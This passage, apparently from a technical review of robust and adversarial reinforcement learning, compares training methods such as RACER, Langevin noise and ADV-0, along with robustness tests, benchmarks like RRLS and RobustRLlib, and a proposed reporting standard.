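| Training method | Pendulum, A2C | Pendulum, SAC | Half-cheetah, A2C | Half-cheetah, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal learning rates | 60% | 61% | 361 | 990 |
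| Faster adversary only | 36% | 52% | 316 | 1,218 |
| Faster adversary and anticipating critic | 79% | 67% | 972 | 1,444 |

The full method performed best every time, but speeding up the adversary alone lowered the result in three of the four cases, even though this part has the simplest theory. Most of the improvement seems to come from the anticipating critic. It multiplies the computation for each gradient step by about 5.5 with A2C and about 10.5 with SAC, or 1.8 with SAC if an approximation is used.

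Wang and colleagues also trained a four-legged robot in simulation against pulls of up to 50 newtons. A person then tugged at the real robot. With the policy from MAGICS, the robot stayed upright for 25 seconds under pulls that peaked above 120 newtons, while with the policy from an earlier method it fell under a weaker pull. The person pulled by hand, so the two policies didn't face identical tests.

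In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) also make the defender the leader, in tasks such as traffic-light control. They argue that a leader faces a smoother problem than when the two sides move as equals, where a small change in the attack can cause a large change in the defence.

They also give a guarantee that doesn't require the game to settle. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a policy's action probabilities change by at most $\ell$ for each unit of change in the observation. Observation errors of size $\epsilon$ then change the policy's value by at most $2\ell\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. For $\ell=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this bound is 2 when $\gamma=0.9$, where values range from −10 to 10. When $\gamma=0.99$, values range from −100 to 100 and the bound is 200, so it doesn't rule out any possible change.

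### Randomised, multiple and weaker adversaries

Other remedies change what each player trains against. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020) look for a mixed equilibrium, in which each player draws its network weights from a probability distribution. Their algorithm approximates these draws by adding random noise to every gradient step, and it reduces the noise as training goes on.

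The return $x^2y^2-xy$ illustrates the benefit of noisy steps. Its equilibrium is at $(0,0)$, but every point with $xy=0.5$ is also stationary. At those points, the agent's choice is the worst possible reply to the adversary's. In continuous time, both ordinary gradient and extragradient training end at such a point if they start with $xy>0.5$. With noisy steps, the expected value of $xy$ falls from 0.5 to about 0.49 in two steps, starting from $x=y\approx0.71$ with a step size of 0.1. The proof covers this two-step drift in a two-variable polynomial and does not show that the algorithm reaches an equilibrium in reinforcement learning.

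In the experiments, the robot carried out a blend of 90% of the agent's action and 10% of the adversary's. On simulated robots with altered masses, the noisy method did better than ordinary gradient and extragradient training, averaged over five runs. It also worked on the inverted pendulum, where an earlier method had failed. But Kamalaruban and colleagues found that noisy training on the ordinary return, with no robust objective, did as well as or better than gradient training on the robust one, so at least part of the benefit may come from the exploration added by the noise.

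A designer can apply averaging to training by keeping a population of adversaries, perhaps including old ones, and drawing one for each run, so the agent can't forget how to handle an earlier attack. In the game with payoffs of 50 and 100, an agent that faces only the latest adversary keeps switching between $a$ and $b$. If it faces $p=0.1$ and $p=0.9$ equally often, both actions earn 75 on average, so it has no reason to switch. But it also has no reason to randomise, and always choosing $a$ still has a worst case of 55. A population of adversaries can therefore stop the cycling without producing a robust policy, unless the designer also mixes the agent's policies.

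Curricula start with a weak adversary and strengthen it during training. Wu and colleagues describe two versions. One raises the adversary's strength on a schedule set by hand. In the other, QARL (Reddi and colleagues, 2024), the adversary starts with nearly random choices and gradually becomes more rational.

The game $xy$ suggests why smoothing of this kind can help. With a quadratic penalty of weight $w$ on both players, even simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1 converge if $w$ is above about 0.05. If a curriculum removes the smoothing completely, the players return to the original game and can start circling again, but by then they may be close to the equilibrium, where the local guarantees apply.

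### Do the remedies beat the original method?

In September 2026, Wu and colleagues compared several remedies on the same four tasks, all using SAC as the learning algorithm. They also introduced RACER, a method that makes two changes to QARL.

The first change in RACER penalizes the adversary when the agent is in a risky state, such as having its torso too low. Without this penalty, the adversary can keep knocking the agent over, and a walker that is already falling learns little about walking. In a test on the walker, weakening the attacks in risky states gave higher returns than leaving them unchanged, and strengthening them made training much less stable. The penalty also changes the max-min problem, because the agent gets less practice at recovering from a push when it is already off balance.

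RACER's second change is to penalise the squared gap between SAC's two critics, scaled by the typical size of their estimates. SAC learns from the lower estimate to counteract a tendency to overestimate. If the critics estimate 10 and 6, the agent learns from 6, although the average is 8. Adversarial training makes the critics disagree more, so the estimates become systematically too low.

After training, Wu and colleagues froze each agent and trained a new adversary against it. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation over five runs.

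| Method | Walker | Hopper | Cheetah | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| Langevin noise | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238.0 ± 179.9 |
| Curriculum set by hand | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301.1 ± 21.5 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

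RACER has the highest mean on every task, but the margins are small given only five runs. On the walker, it leads QARL by 46 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 30. On the hopper, the spread is larger than the gap between any two methods.

The original method's strong results are more surprising. It has a higher mean than Langevin noise and the hand-set curriculum on all four tasks, and a higher mean than QARL on two. Kamalaruban and colleagues had found that Langevin noise did better than the original method, but they used different learning algorithms and a different kind of adversary, so evidence from one set-up may not carry over to another. Wu and colleagues also designed the method that did best, and a comparison of this kind cannot rule out that some of the other methods needed more careful tuning.

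### Adversarial traffic

Self-driving cars are a natural application, because dangerous situations are rare in recorded traffic. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), the adversary controls other vehicles in simulated scenes built from real driving logs. The method, called ADV-0, starts with a generator trained on ordinary traffic. If the generator gives a trajectory $Y$ the probability $\hat p(Y)$, and $J(Y)$ is the driving policy's return when it meets that trajectory, the ideal adversary uses

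$$p(Y)\propto\hat p(Y)\,e^{-J(Y)/\tau}$$

This is the soft-robust adversary with a Kullback-Leibler penalty, applied to whole trajectories instead of next states. It makes harmful behaviour more likely, but behaviour that is implausible in real traffic remains unlikely. The penalty weight $\tau$ limits the adversary, as the force limit does for robots.

To approximate this distribution, ADV-0's generator proposes several trajectories, and a quick geometric calculation estimates how well the current driving policy would do against each. The method then updates the generator to make the more harmful of two proposals more likely, and the driving policy trains against the new traffic. Comparing pairs avoids the unstable gradients of ordinary adversary training.

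The paper proves that training converges to a unique equilibrium of the penalised game, but only if every update is exact. In practice the geometric calculation is approximate, and it did not always select the most damaging attack. The driving policy's average return was 29.9 under the selected attacks, compared with 27.6 under the worst of the proposed trajectories.

A second theorem shows that the return in real traffic is at least the return in adversarial traffic minus $\sqrt2\,\gamma V_{\max}\sqrt D/(1-\gamma)$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value and $D$ is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained generator and the original one. With $\gamma=0.99$, the subtracted term exceeds $V_{\max}$ unless $D$ is below about 0.00005, so the bound is unlikely to be useful for a trained adversary.

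The table gives the share of simulated scenes that ended in a crash, averaged over six learning algorithms with five runs each. The attacks in the last column came from a separate generator, SAGE, and none of the policies had trained on them.

| Traffic used for training | Recorded traffic | SAGE attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 20.9% | 33.9% |
| Hand-designed attacks | 20.1% | 31.2% |
| CAT, an earlier adversarial method | 18.3% | 30.7% |
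| ADV-0 without updates to the generator | 16.7% | 27.0% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 26.3% |

Adversarial training reduced crashes in ordinary traffic as well as under attack. ADV-0 kept most of its advantage over CAT when the generator stayed fixed. Letting the adversary keep learning, which makes training a game between two learners, lowered the crash rate by less than one percentage point in either test, though against ADV-0's own attacks the rate fell from 31.7% to 28.9%.

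The driving experiments also tested how strong the adversary should be. With $\tau$ close to zero, the method always chose the most harmful trajectory it had found. The driving policy then learned less well than at $\tau=0.1$, probably because the attacks overwhelmed it early in training. At $\tau=5$, the attacks were little more than random variation and rarely exposed a weakness.

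## How can a learned policy's robustness be tested?

A training curve plots the current policy's return against the current adversary. It may level off because the players have reached a Nash equilibrium, because they are stuck at a local equilibrium, or because the adversary is too weak to find the policy's faults, and the curve would look the same in all three cases. For example, a driver who always goes fast and has only met dry roads has a steady return of 10 but a worst-case return of 0.

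### Exploitability

Exploitability is the gain available to a fresh best response. To compute it, freeze the policy $\pi$ and the model $\bar P$ that the adversary uses at the end of training. Then let a new agent respond to $\bar P$ and a new adversary respond to $\pi$, and add up their gains:

$$E=\Bigl[\max_{\pi'}R(\pi',\bar P)-R(\pi,\bar P)\Bigr]+\Bigl[R(\pi,\bar P)-\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)\Bigr]$$

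Neither bracket can be negative, and both are zero only at a Nash equilibrium. The sum also limits how far $\pi$ can fall short of a robust policy. Since $\bar P$ belongs to the ambiguity set, no policy's worst-case return can exceed $\max_{\pi'}R(\pi',\bar P)$, and therefore

$$\max_{\pi'}\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi',P)-\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)\le E$$

A tester needs to check both whether a new adversary can lower the return and whether a new driver can raise it, because one check can find no improvement when the other does. If the fast driver ends training on ice, the return is already 0, so a new adversary can't lower it, but a new driver could raise it to 5 by slowing down. If the fast driver ends training on a dry road, a new driver can't improve on the return of 10, but a new adversary could lower it to 0 by switching to ice.

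In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) use a one-sided version, the negative of the policy's worst-case return. Lower is better, and the measure doesn't depend on the training adversary. They computed it exactly in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, by searching the whole game tree. That search is impossible in Robosumo, where simulated robots wrestle, so they instead trained a new attacker with PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

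### Why a trained attacker gives only an upper bound

If an attacker stays inside the ambiguity set and settles on the model $P_{\text{attack}}$, then

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)\;\le\;R(\pi,P_{\text{attack}})$$

The policy's true worst-case return may be much lower than its return under this attack. In the lane-keeping example, the ordinary controller ($K=0.618$) has a cost of 1.6 with no push. An attacker that has learned to push with $L=0.3$ raises the cost to 2.1, and one that reaches $L=0.5$ raises it to 2.8. The cost is 8.4 at $L=0.6$ and infinite at $L=0.618$, so a tester who stopped at $L=0.5$ might mistakenly call the controller fairly robust.

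One attack that researchers considered strong altered a simulated robot's observations and made it stop moving, which left it with a small positive return. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) treated the attack as a reinforcement learning problem, and the new attacker made the robot move away from its goal and collect a large negative return.

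Testing a policy against its own training adversary is an even weaker test. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) found that new adversaries could exploit policies trained against a single one. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023), several robust multi-agent methods did well against their training adversaries but failed against stronger ones at test time. Retraining a policy against the attacker that beat it does not reliably fix the problem, because the retrained policy can do worse against other attackers, as Liu and colleagues point out.

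A thorough test needs many attackers. According to *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), attacker settings that work against one defence often fail against another, so testers have to tune the attackers separately for each policy. The paper tested every agent against three types of attacker, using 1,296 of one type, 600 of another and 432 of the third, whereas earlier work had used 30, 50 or 216 in total. It recommends reporting both the lowest return and the average return against the most damaging few per cent of attackers.

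Taking the lowest of many noisy measurements introduces an error in the other direction. Suppose a policy's true average return is 100 against all 1,296 attackers, and each measured average has a standard error of 10. The lowest measured average will be about 67. The tester can correct this by running the apparently strongest attacker again on fresh episodes.

These problems affect the comparison of RACER with earlier adversarial methods. Wu and colleagues don't report how long they trained the adversaries that attacked the frozen policies. In two of the older methods, the adversary acted through the agent's own controls instead of pushing on the body, so the rows of the comparison may not share an ambiguity set. Wu and colleagues also never attacked the policy from ordinary training, so its average return of 261 on the walker can't show whether adversarial training helped.

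### Grids, exact evaluation and certificates

A simpler test varies physical parameters such as mass and friction over a grid and runs the policy at every point. The lowest return on the grid is again an upper bound on the worst-case return, since the policy may do worse between the points. The number of points also grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten values each, three parameters give 1,000 environments and six give a million.

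*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) compared grid search with CMA-ES, a search method that concentrates its samples where earlier ones gave the lowest returns. CMA-ES worked poorly on the four-legged Ant robot, which moves chaotically when mass and friction are close to zero, making the returns too noisy to guide the search.

Testing on a grid of environments and testing against an adversary cover different ambiguity sets, so they can rank policies differently. In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) tested the method of Pinto and colleagues and a method whose adversary blends its own action into the agent's. On the half-cheetah, policies from Pinto and colleagues' method averaged −74 against that method's adversary, while policies from the action-blending method averaged 10,990 against theirs. On a grid of friction and mass values, Pinto and colleagues'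 method had the higher worst-case score. Zouitine and colleagues warn against using the scores against adversaries to judge which method is better, because the two adversaries had different powers.

Exact evaluation is practical mainly for small problems with rectangular sets, since it is NP-hard in general for coupled sets. A tester can also use small problems to check a learned attacker, by comparing its result with the known answer.

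Formal certificates give a lower bound on a policy's worst-case performance. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) allows for the agent's observation being wrong by up to a fixed amount, and the agent takes the action with the best worst-case value over all the states it could be in. If two actions appear to be worth 8 and 7 but could be worth as little as 3 and 6, it takes the second. This protects against a faulty sensor but not against changed friction, and it relies on the network's value estimates being right. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) also estimates a lower bound, using recorded experience and no attacker, but the bound isn't proven because the estimate comes from a learned network.

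Some certificates are valid but too loose to be useful. This can be true of Bukharin and colleagues' bound for observation errors. Liu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for an attacker who controls another agent with some probability at each step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, their bound gives no information unless that probability is below 1 in 200.

| Test | Ambiguity set it covers | Result | What it misses |
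|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter grid | The grid points, usually fixed for a whole run | Upper bound on the worst case | Values between points, other parameters, changes during a run |
| New attackers | The forces or distortions open to the attacker, usually chosen at every step | Upper bound | Attacks that training did not find |
| Exact evaluation | A stated rectangular set in a small problem | Exact worst case | Models outside the set, and any coupling between states |
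| Certificate | Often bounded errors in observations or another agent's actions | Lower bound, if its assumptions hold | Often changes in the dynamics |

### Current benchmarks

The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS) was an early standard test. It has six simulated robots, each with up to three uncertain parameters, and reports the worst and average returns over a grid of parameter values. The parameters stay fixed during a run, so the ambiguity set is coupled.

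*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) widened the range to more than 60 tasks, including tasks with safety limits and tasks with several agents. It can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment, at random or through an adversary, at every step or only occasionally. The disturbance can be present during both training and testing or, for a harder test, only during testing. The returns of PPO and SAC on the half-cheetah task dropped quickly as noise increased, especially when the agents had not trained with it.

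One adversary in Robust Gymnasium is a large language model that receives the agent's state and reward and returns a falsified state. It lowered PPO's return on the Ant task more than uniform random noise from the same range did. A prompted language model is not a best response, so this test too gives only an upper bound on the policy's worst-case return. Robust Gymnasium mainly reports average returns under disturbance, which don't measure the worst case over an ambiguity set.

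In the broadest comparison so far, *RobustRLlib* (October 2026), Chen, Hu and colleagues froze policies from 14 robust and six standard algorithms and tested them in 220 altered environments. They trained each method five times and ran 20 episodes per condition. For three walking and running robots, for example, they changed gravity by 10% at the mildest level and 40% at the most severe. A random policy scores about 0, and an expert or similar reference scores 100.

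The benchmark's headline scores are also averages. A policy that scores 100 in nine environments and 0 in the tenth averages 90, so it ranks above one that scores 85 in all ten. The benchmark does include an adversarial attack on observations, but the attack searches for the distortion that most changes the agent's action, which may not be the one that most lowers its return.

### Do robust methods beat ordinary training?

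Robust methods score higher than standard ones on average, but their advantage shrinks as the changes become more severe. Chen and colleagues found that robust methods led by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and by 5.1 under the most severe, while both groups' scores fell.

Part of this lead comes from the learning algorithms the robust methods build on. The next table separates the two effects, with 95% intervals in brackets. Offline methods learn from a fixed dataset.

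| Type of robust method | Gain over its own base algorithm | Gain over the average standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) |
| Online, changed training environments | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Offline, changed data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) |
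| Offline, generated future paths | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) |

Even the gain of 5.5 may be partly due to longer training. Two of the methods in that group, ATLA and a variant of it, use an adversary that distorts observations during training. They were trained for about five million steps, compared with two million for ordinary PPO. Chen and colleagues kept this imbalance because the original ATLA work had it too.

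### Do they beat random variation?

Domain randomisation aims for high average performance, so it isn't a max-min method, although RobustRLlib classifies it as robust. It takes little computation and is hard to outperform. In a separate set of tests on the hopper, SAC with domain randomisation did best of the online methods when the dynamics changed or the robot's commands arrived late. The ATLA variant did best when noise or an attack affected the observations or actions.

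Random variation does less well on worst-case scores. The RRLS results below come from ten training runs per method, again scaled so that TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

| Task | Domain randomisation | M2TD3 | Method of Pinto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.06 ± 0.16 | 1.00 ± 0.27 | 0.44 ± 0.30 |
| Half-cheetah | 1.07 ± 0.36 | 1.00 ± 0.16 | 0.13 ± 0.08 |
| Hopper | 0.86 ± 0.82 | 1.00 ± 0.65 | 0.50 ± 0.22 |
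| Humanoid standing up | 0.04 ± 4.10 | 1.00 ± 3.32 | 0.44 ± 2.94 |
| Walker | 0.57 ± 0.37 | 1.00 ± 0.63 | 0.12 ± 0.09 |

M2TD3 is clearly better than random variation only on the Ant. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that the half-cheetah stays balanced even when its mass or friction changes, so it has little need for worst-case training. On the humanoid, results vary so much that M2TD3's lead over ordinary TD3 is smaller than its standard error of about 1.3. RobustRLlib does not include M2TD3, so its results can't show whether the best current max-min methods beat random variation.

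The range of variation also matters. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared training without randomisation to training with four widths of randomisation, using 15 fixed test environments. Narrow ranges often helped when the test environments were centred on the nominal environment, but wider ranges could reduce these gains. The best width depended on the task and the algorithm.

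Combined disturbances are still a problem for every approach. Chen and colleagues exposed the ATLA variant and their strongest offline method to several changes at once, such as altered masses, weaker motors, pushes and delays. Both dropped below half their nominal scores. A policy can also earn a high return while behaving unsafely. In a drawer-opening task, PPO with domain randomisation opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes but exceeded the allowed strain on the robot's joints in every episode. A method that also penalised unsafe outcomes had the same success rate and stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes.

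### A reporting standard

Anyone claiming that a policy is robust should first state the ambiguity set and its radius in physical units, such as "friction from 0.1 to 4.0". They should also state whether the adversary fixes the model for a whole run or chooses again at every step, and whether the adversary sees the agent's action. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether two worst-case figures refer to the same problem.

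A report should give the nominal and worst-case returns side by side, in raw units, for the robust policy and for its base algorithm with the same amount of training. A domain-randomised policy should go through the same tests. If the worst case comes from an attacker, the report should give the number of attackers, the settings tried and the training steps for each. It should also show how the lowest return changes with more attackers, settings and training steps. If that return is still falling at the end of the search, the true worst case is probably lower.

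A robustness report should show the worst case of each training run, not just an average with an error bar, because averaging the runs first can hide their failures. Suppose one run earns 0 in environment A and 100 in environment B, and another does the reverse. Averaging the runs gives 50 in both environments, so the worst case appears to be 50, although each policy's worst case is 0. The test also needs enough runs. Wu and colleagues' hopper results use five runs per method, but it would take about 150 for RACER's lead over QARL to reach two standard errors.

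Finally, tests should include conditions that weren't used in training. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends testing parameter values, sensor conditions and delays held out from training, because domain randomisation doesn't guarantee robustness to arbitrary conditions. Tests can also usefully include kinds of disturbance that were absent from training, since some protection may carry over. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), language models that use software tools were trained with several kinds of disturbance, but never with temporary tool failures. This training still closed about 27% of the performance gap that such failures caused, apparently because the models retried more persistently.
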